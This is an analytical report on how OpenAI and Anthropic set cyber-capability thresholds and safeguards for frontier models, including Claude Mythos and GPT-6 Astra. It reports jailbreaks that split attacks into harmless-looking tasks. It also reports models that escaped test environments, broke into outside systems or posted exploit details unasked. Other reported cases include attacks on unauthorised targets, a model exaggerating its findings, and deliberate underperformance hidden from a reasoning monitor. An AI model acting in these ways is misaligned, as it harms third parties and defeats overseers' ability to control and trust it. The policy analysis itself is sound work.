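### From red-team hours to expected harm

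OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently" minimized the risk. It relied on an internal report, which OpenAI published in summary. The summary includes the number of hours OpenAI's hired attackers spent, but no estimate of how much harm those hours would prevent. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could make that estimate.

Suppose an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and can use *Q* answers a day. Without safeguards, the work takes *r*/*Q* days. If getting round the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, the attacker's chance of success is the same as before but comes later:

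Chance with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days

In an invented example, an attacker needs 40 answers and uses four a day, so the work takes ten days. Safeguards add 30 days, making it 40. If 80% of attackers would persist for ten days but only 20% for 40, the safeguards stop three-quarters of those who would otherwise have finished. The developer can then use the remaining chance of success to calculate the expected harm, much as SaferAI does.

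An attacker who can reuse one jailbreak for every request makes most of the effort once, so *E*(*r*) hardly grows with the number of requests. The ten-hour jailbreak would therefore add little more than a working day to the ten-day project. The real delay could be longer, because the Institute's testers are experts and account bans would slow an attacker down. Clymer and colleagues would measure the delay from bans separately by having another team try to get round the identity checks.

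Their safety case also requires the tested safeguards to be no stronger than those in use. It is doubtful whether OpenAI's tests met this condition. Its hired attackers used earlier models and faced a monitor that blocked individual messages. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that with GPT-5.3-Codex the company had looked for suspicious users and switched them to a weaker model, and that it developed blocks on individual messages later. If so, the 3,526 hours of testing measured how hard it was to beat a somewhat different system from the one real attackers faced.

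### Why cyber is harder than biology

Clymer and colleagues' worked example involves novices who spend at least two weeks on an attempt, and its evidence refers to pathogen development. They write that this kind of safety case is harder to make when there are many routes to harm, when an attacker needs only a few answers, or when the attack is quick. All three conditions can apply to cyberattacks.

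Fast attacks are a particular problem because the developer has a month to fix failing safeguards. In one simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a fix within a month would have been soon enough. In RAND's tests, Claude Code finished each attack chain in under an hour. Attacks on real networks would take longer, but an attacker could still finish well within a month.

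The larger difficulty is that defenders need the same help as attackers. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from a thief who copied the code and wants to exploit them. An AI developer can refuse to help make dangerous pathogens without hindering many legitimate users, but refusing to help find software flaws would leave many of them unfixed.

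An attacker can also divide a campaign into small tasks that each look harmless. OpenAI lists this as a remaining risk and calls it under-studied. A monitor that judges one message at a time could miss the campaign, but blocking every task that could be part of one would obstruct ordinary programming.

This is why identity matters more in the cyber argument. When two people send the same request, OpenAI can give a fuller answer to the one it has verified. The company also hopes defenders with good models will fix flaws before attackers find them. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, that would lower the chance of a successful attack or the damage it does. OpenAI gave no estimate of either effect, so its public argument doesn't show whether help to defenders outweighs help to attackers.

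### The dispute over OpenAI's commitments

The safeguards described so far are meant to stop malicious users. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model with High cyber capability internally at large scale. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

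OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a whole cyberattack. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its experts agreed.

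Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher's account of the dispute for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The framework's wording mostly supports the critics. It lists the misalignment safeguards as a requirement for High cyber capability, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear beside that requirement, in OpenAI's explanation of the risk that a model could escape the company's controls. The explanation can be read as limiting the requirement, but if OpenAI meant this, it could have written the limit into the requirement or amended the framework before the release.

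This interpretation matters because OpenAI admitted that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. The monitoring checked the model's work after the fact, so it couldn't prevent harm, though its results did suggest that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

OpenAI's defence is also an inability argument, and it is weaker than the one OpenAI had just given up. OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It treated the model as High for misuse because it couldn't rule that level out, but for autonomy it accepted having no evidence that the model had reached the relevant level as sufficient.

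The evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could run a whole attack was mixed. CAISI had seen the model make progress over tens of hours, and on the day of the release OpenAI wrote that models could now work autonomously "for hours or even days". But working for a long time doesn't show that a model can run a whole attack, and GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, which tests long operations. A month later, OpenAI added that in monitoring the model's internal use, it had seen only a limited ability to stay coherent and keep pursuing a goal.

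In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. OpenAI would have to pay at most $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

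The autonomy defence became harder to use for later models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had worked independently for days, and that Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. These models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. It does show that OpenAI could have relied on the absence of that autonomy for only a few months.

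### GPT-5.4 Thinking

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with High cyber safeguards. Again, the model had passed every canary threshold, so OpenAI couldn't rule out High capability. The safeguards had to distinguish attackers from a much larger and more varied group of users than a specialised coding model would have.

GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, or 73%, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had not changed the cut-off, it can therefore be no higher than 73%. GPT-5.2-Codex had also scored 73% in December, but on a set without the four newest scenarios, so a published cut-off would mean little unless OpenAI also specified the scenarios it applied to.

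Irregular's results changed more. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of CyScenarioBench's 11 challenges, though its average success rate was only 11%. A month earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had failed every challenge, which was some of the best remaining evidence that OpenAI's models couldn't run a long operation. The speed of this change is a good argument for the "cannot rule out" rule, since a company that had waited for clear proof of High capability would have had very little time to prepare safeguards.

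OpenAI also stopped switching users to a weaker model when their requests looked suspicious. It began blocking individual high-risk messages from customers whose data it doesn't keep, unless they had joined Trusted Access for Cyber. For other customers, OpenAI could review activity later and act against the account.

In April OpenAI expanded Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can analyse software without its source code. OpenAI initially limited it to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. It said the current safeguards on its ordinary models reduced cyber risk enough for broad release, and it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for upcoming, more powerful models.

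OpenAI also wrote that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold", because people were already using better scaffolds and more computing power to get stronger capabilities out of existing models.

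## Anthropic's treatment of cyber capability and Claude Mythos

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has never set a formal cyber threshold in its main safety policy. In April 2026 it withheld a model from general release, largely because the model was so good at hacking, although the policy did not require it to do so.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), between September 2023 and July 2026. The first included cyberattacks as an example in a tentative sketch of a risk level that Anthropic had not yet defined. The second, published in October 2024, introduced capability thresholds, but only for CBRN weapons and for AI that automates AI research.

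Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, included cyber on a separate list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic described this capability as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and gave the examples of discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. It promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and document notable results. It would also consider releasing models with advanced cyber capabilities in phases, or giving different users different levels of access.

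Anthropic gave two reasons for not setting a cyber threshold. It didn't yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards should follow. It also thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, because defenders could use the same capabilities. For CBRN weapons, by contrast, it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

The second reason is a good reason to design cyber safeguards differently, but a weaker reason to have no threshold. OpenAI faced the same dual-use problem but set a threshold, then used its access programme to give defenders more help than other users. Anthropic's description was also broad enough to serve as a rough threshold. It covered models that "enhance" attacks as well as those that automate them, so it would have included a model that made experts much faster.

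Anthropic removed the cyber entry when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four thresholds: making known chemical or biological weapons, developing new ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automating research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the same four areas. Its changelog goes back to 2023 and mentions no cyber threshold.

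The newer versions give general reasons for leaving cyber out. Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". None of the costly attacks of the past decade came close to that, so there is a case for the omission. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks lawmakers to regulate four kinds of catastrophic risk, including cyber. It is hard to see why Anthropic's own policy shouldn't cover it too.

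Anthropic assesses cyber capability in tiers for legal purposes. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 came into force. The framework covers cyber offence, and Anthropic says it includes a tiered system for evaluating models against each risk. The harms it covers include more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore works with two very different levels of harm, but it has cyber tiers only for the lower one, whereas OpenAI uses similar cyber thresholds for both.

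### Tests that could not trigger anything

In 2025 Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills mainly with CTFs and published the results in system cards, but no score could trigger a safeguard under the RSP. The scores rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved about three-quarters of its Cybench challenges when given ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released that February, had solved about half as many.

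In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests, meaning its scores were too high for the tests to measure further progress. That same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed all its canary thresholds, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards. Anthropic added monitoring for cyber misuse to Opus 4.6 but had no cyber rating to reconsider.

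### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Between those two models, Anthropic learned what skilled attackers could do with Claude. In mid-September 2025 it detected hackers using Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November that year.

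Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion campaign. The attackers got around Claude's training by dividing the operation into harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. They broke into only a small number of their targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

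Some security researchers doubted this account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group didn't believe that attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and Anthropic reported that they relied mostly on widely available tools. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack for others to check. Anthropic soon corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

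The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret even if accurate. If staff time were the only limit, people who did 20% of the work could run five times as many operations, and people who did 10% could run ten times as many. The gain would be smaller if the decisions they still made were the slowest part.

A threshold defined by help to novices captures this campaign poorly. If Anthropic identified the attackers correctly, they already had skills and state support, and Claude mainly gave them more labour. Under AISI's inability template, this would count as no uplift, because a state team that attacks more targets with the same staff stays in its tier. The sceptics' view doesn't support the novice threshold either, because they disputed how much Claude had contributed and didn't argue that it had made novices capable of such attacks.

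The campaign also bears on OpenAI's argument later that month that a model has to be consistent to count as High. Claude made frequent errors and most of the intrusions failed, but the attackers still got into some organisations. With about 30 targets, the group apparently didn't need Claude to be consistent.

### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance, and could turn many of them into working exploits. Anthropic had begun to prefer this kind of evidence to benchmarks, but it also ran three standardised tests.

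| Test | What the model had to do | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 35 public CTFs, with ten attempts at each | Solved every challenge on every attempt | Too easy to measure further progress |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from short descriptions, with one attempt at each | 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 | People had already discovered the flaws |
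| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser into exploits, in 250 attempts | Exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably | Left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences |

The Firefox result shows the biggest change in skill. In earlier work with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, though almost all its successes in the main test used the same two bugs. A real attacker would also have to get past the defences that Anthropic left out of the test.

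One result in the system card, however, suggests that good maintenance still offered some protection. The model had been good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but it found no new exploits when outside evaluators gave it the harder task of escaping a properly configured and fully updated one. The evaluators did, however, test an early version of the model.

Anthropic gave a limited set of organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's terms restrict them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitors three categories of use: prohibited uses such as developing worms, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as looking for vulnerabilities. It didn't block any of these for the partner organisations. It planned to block prohibited uses and most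 high-risk dual uses in future models on general release.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision to withhold Claude Mythos "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and it rated catastrophic risk as low in the areas the policy covers. It restricted access because it judged that the same skills that help defenders could speed up attacks if everyone had them.

People disagreed about what the footnote implied. In the discussion of the online essay *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one view was that the RSP had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have restricted the model because of specific threats, while the RSP was meant to address the danger of an unexpectedly powerful general intelligence. The commenter is probably right about the policy's purpose, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because Anthropic chose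 that purpose and the model it considered too dangerous to release fell outside it.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the company's new policy took effect. The new policy omitted the previous policy's cyber entry. That entry's first example was discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, which is close to what Anthropic then found the model could do. The entry had also suggested phased releases and tiered access, both of which Anthropic later used.

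Cyber capability affects the RSP indirectly, through the threshold for sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model but also probably its riskiest in this respect, partly because a model that is good at hacking can do more damage when it misbehaves. In one test, Anthropic asked an earlier version to escape from a secured computer and contact a researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. For the first time, Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use.

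### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview separately. Its researchers gave the model network access to the targets and told it to attack them, so the results show what it could do when directed.

The model averaged a 73% success rate on expert-level CTFs over five runs. On the 32-step company network, AISI gave it ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished three times and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was still improving when it reached the token limit.

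The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so it could sometimes finish, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

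*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had completed the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the company network could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that Anthropic had also given this version to its partners. AISI's first results were therefore out of date within about a month, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

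Because neither range had active defenders, AISI concluded that such tests would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It planned new tests with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

Others thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but a weaker one to restricting it, since Anthropic justified the restriction mainly by the zero-days the model found in real software. Both models may also have been dangerous, and OpenAI too relaxed.

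### One model, two releases

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same new model under two names: Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 for general use, with cyber misuse blocked. Anthropic applied safety test results for Mythos 5 "by extension" to Fable 5. A blogger's analysis, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic had delayed general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready.

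Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't make an inability argument for Fable 5, because the model has all of Mythos 5's hacking skill. Its safety depends instead on programs that detect and block dangerous requests. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic gave these programs a wider safety margin than before, so they block some ambiguous requests that are harmless, which hinders programmers and defenders.

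According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic details Claude Fable 5 cybersecurity safeguards*, researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July after a 19-day suspension, with a new program that blocked more than 99% of attempts to use Amazon's method. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed that flaw, but little evidence that the safeguards would stop methods nobody has reported yet.

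Anthropic also proposed a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale takes into account how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how broad the gain is. So Anthropic was willing to define levels in advance for failures of its safeguards, but its RSP still had none for cyber capability itself. Anthropic's August Risk Report, a regular assessment that the RSP requires, had no chapter on cyber and no cyber rating, as ai.rud.is points out.

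### Rules and judgement

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is a good example of the benefits of case-by-case judgement. Anthropic noticed a danger its policy didn't cover and restricted the model within six weeks of its first internal use. The restriction may also have been stricter than a rule would have required. OpenAI's High threshold allows general release once the company considers its safeguards sufficient, so a company following that rule might have spent those weeks improving its safeguards and then released the model to everyone.

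But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview as a matter of judgement, which doesn't commit it to restricting future models. It could have released the model to everyone without breaking the RSP. It didn't state a capability level at which it would restrict another model, so outsiders can't predict its next decision or show that it was inconsistent. Commercial pressure makes this more worrying. In the 2026 versions of the RSP, Anthropic explains that it can't commit to following its full safety recommendations alone, because a developer that pauses may fall behind less careful ones. The same reasoning could persuade it to release a dangerous model once a competitor had done so.

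Formal thresholds constrain companies less than they appear to. Google can move its alert threshold, and OpenAI interpreted its requirement for misalignment safeguards as not applying to GPT-5.3-Codex. Even so, OpenAI's critics could quote that requirement and accuse the company of breaking it. Anthropic's RSP has no cyber requirement, so the company's critics would have to rely on its compliance framework, which has the advantage that California law requires Anthropic to follow it.

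Anthropic's 2025 policy was a reasonable compromise. It described the worrying cyber capability in advance and committed Anthropic to testing for it, but left the response open. Anthropic could restore that part of the policy and also require itself to explain publicly, before release, what it will do about any model that fits the description. It wouldn't need to choose a test score that might soon be out of date, and it would still have to justify a decision to do nothing.

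Any such description would need frequent revision. On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their view that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The official text, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), attributes this to AI's effect on the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks, which is a broader concern than whether AI helps novices.

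CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies also expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, despite companies' efforts to withhold them. The agencies cited no specific classified evidence for this, but AISI's estimates suggest a similar timeline. If downloadable models stayed four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, they would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Project Glasswing would then have given defenders a few months' head start in finding and fixing flaws.

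## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although no rule required it to. Four months later, OpenAI also had a model that could find and exploit zero-days in well-defended software, but its framework included a relevant rule, the Critical threshold.

### The two conditions for Critical

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The table gives the exact terms from OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

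| | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" |
| Targets | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "hardened targets" |
| Human help | "without human intervention" | "given only a high level desired goal" |

A model could meet the first condition in a laboratory, without attacking anyone's network, because the condition covers only finding flaws and writing exploits. The second condition requires a complete attack, but it doesn't require many targets.

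The main difference between High and Critical is novelty. A model that broke into thousands of companies through known flaws would be High, because it would remove a limit on how many attacks criminals can run. To be Critical, it would also have to find new flaws or devise new strategies, however many companies it attacked. OpenAI worried about novel attacks because they are unpredictable and scarce. It also feared that one person with a Critical model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

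The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing this definition of Critical, OpenAI announced that a model had reached it.

### From the August warning to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It began strengthening its safeguards before it had determined what the model could do, as it had done with High capability since February.

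OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of any High model. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also calls for extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, even if it hasn't yet.

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but didn't stop it completely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would go slower until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. A significant number of these activities were still on hold on 18 August.

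OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but later linked that pause to the Hugging Face break-in in July, not to Astra's test results. It held back larger training runs for future Astra versions longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this satisfied the requirement to halt. OpenAI could resume work once it had specified a Critical standard, and it could decide for itself what that standard should be. The 2025 framework lists detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI's August announcements described many new controls but did not set out a general standard that outsiders could check them against.

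On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

### What the tests showed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench because models scored too close to the maximum. The company used harder tests to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had rated High.

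| Test | What the model had to do | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, which runs the code on web pages in the Chrome browser | Astra scored 100% | Astra may have learned about the flaws in training |
| OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench | Exploit 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended | Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and used two zero-days | All 20 flaws were in the same software |
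| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all of them zero-days, in 22 targets inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | Astra succeeded on 10, Sol on one | OpenAI has further layers of defence behind such software |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, Sol 68.7% | Understanding a program isn't the same as attacking it |
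| Expert assessments | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Astra succeeded against both | There were only two targets |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence that it meets the Critical threshold. Astra received a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it didn't have to find the flaws itself. OpenAI also suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different past flaw from memory.

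OpenAI built the newer set to deal with this problem. Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody had disclosed when its training data ended, so its success on this set is better evidence of skill. The two zero-days are even better evidence, because Astra discovered them when its task was to exploit known flaws.

The expert assessments come closest to the wording of the first condition. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they couldn't give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the targets' source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

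Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their test version lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. This is one stage of an attack, since an attacker would first need some access to the machine.

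The experts intervened once, to tell Astra to switch to the official version of the browser. That seems a minor exception to "without human intervention", because they corrected the test set-up and didn't contribute to the attack.

### Whether this amounts to "many" systems

OpenAI's announcement describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This closely follows the first condition, though "without a person guiding each step" is slightly weaker than "without human intervention". OpenAI published much less evidence on the second condition, because its experts tested whether Astra could write exploits, not whether it could plan and run a whole novel attack.

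OpenAI named only two kinds of hardened target in its own assessments. Irregular, the outside firm that tested Astra, provided broader evidence. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven is a small number. A model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time:

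(1 − 0.35)⁷ ≈ 0.05

OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened", or Astra may have done better in OpenAI's tests because it had web access and dozens of helpers. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access.

Irregular's other results are relevant to the second condition. Astra solved nine of ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. But Astra evaded detection only 52% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex, and evasion matters most against hardened targets.

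One argument for OpenAI's rating is that a major browser or operating system runs on a huge number of machines, including many that do critical work. If "systems" means machines, an exploit for either could reach many of them. If it means kinds of system, the published evidence is weaker. For example, it includes no test on industrial equipment, although OpenAI's own threat scenarios include attacks on such equipment.

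The evidence therefore easily supports OpenAI's August finding that it couldn't rule out Critical, but the September finding that Astra had met the threshold depended on reading "many" generously. The difference between the findings had little practical effect, because OpenAI was already applying the stronger safeguards. Requiring a stricter count would also have meant developing the model for longer before treating it as Critical.

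### Safeguards against misuse

Both during development and after release, OpenAI had to cover two ways that severe harm could occur. Someone might misuse Astra, or Astra might take a harmful action that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI considered three catastrophic misuse scenarios: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The first resembles NotPetya and WannaCry, so OpenAI's planning for Critical draws on familiar kinds of harm, even though the threshold is meant to cover unprecedented threats.

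On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Part of that gap exists because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts specifically to beat its earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is some evidence that Astra learned more than how to recognise particular tricks.

Refusing 91.5% of requests wouldn't be enough on its own. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a better than even chance of at least one success:

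1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needed other safeguards. One program monitors Astra's internal activity and pauses an answer that looks dangerous while a second program checks it. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more kinds of request from accounts it considers high-risk.

Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that defeated these safeguards while leaving the model skilled enough to be dangerous. None succeeded by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The firms' failure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that no such jailbreaks exist.

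OpenAI relied heavily on restricting who could use the hacking skills that made Astra Critical. With the normal safeguards, which apply to most users, Astra usually refused to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, completing 2.4% of requests. With Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

This arrangement makes vetted accounts valuable to attackers. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security and keeps some limits even for them. The arrangement also hinders people without vetted accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI admitted the restrictions would prevent some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

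### Safeguards against unauthorised action

OpenAI turned off its normal safeguards for the July 2026 test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company admitted it could have reacted sooner.

Astra wasn't involved, but the incident made the second pathway central to OpenAI's plans. A developer has to turn off safeguards to find out how well a model can hack, so testing for a threshold can itself be dangerous. Safeguards that apply only to the released product don't help during testing.

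OpenAI had previously monitored only some of the training and testing in which its models could use tools. In August it extended monitoring to all such work with models at least as capable as Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored.

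OpenAI built a similar system for customers' use of Astra. It can pause or end many suspicious tasks, but it runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each action in advance. Astra could therefore do some damage before the system stopped it.

OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was much less likely than Sol to go beyond its instructions. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted easier targets that they had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked these targets in 55% of cases, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol.

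The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it simulated difficult hacking challenges in which the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects or took similar malicious actions in 60 of 499 attempts. With a clearer prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. The Institute couldn't tell how much this behaviour depended on Astra treating the scenario as a possible simulation. The result still weakens the case that Astra reliably identifies unauthorised actions, especially when a rule is unstated.

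Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Astra can control what it writes there much better than Sol can. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test and hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's.

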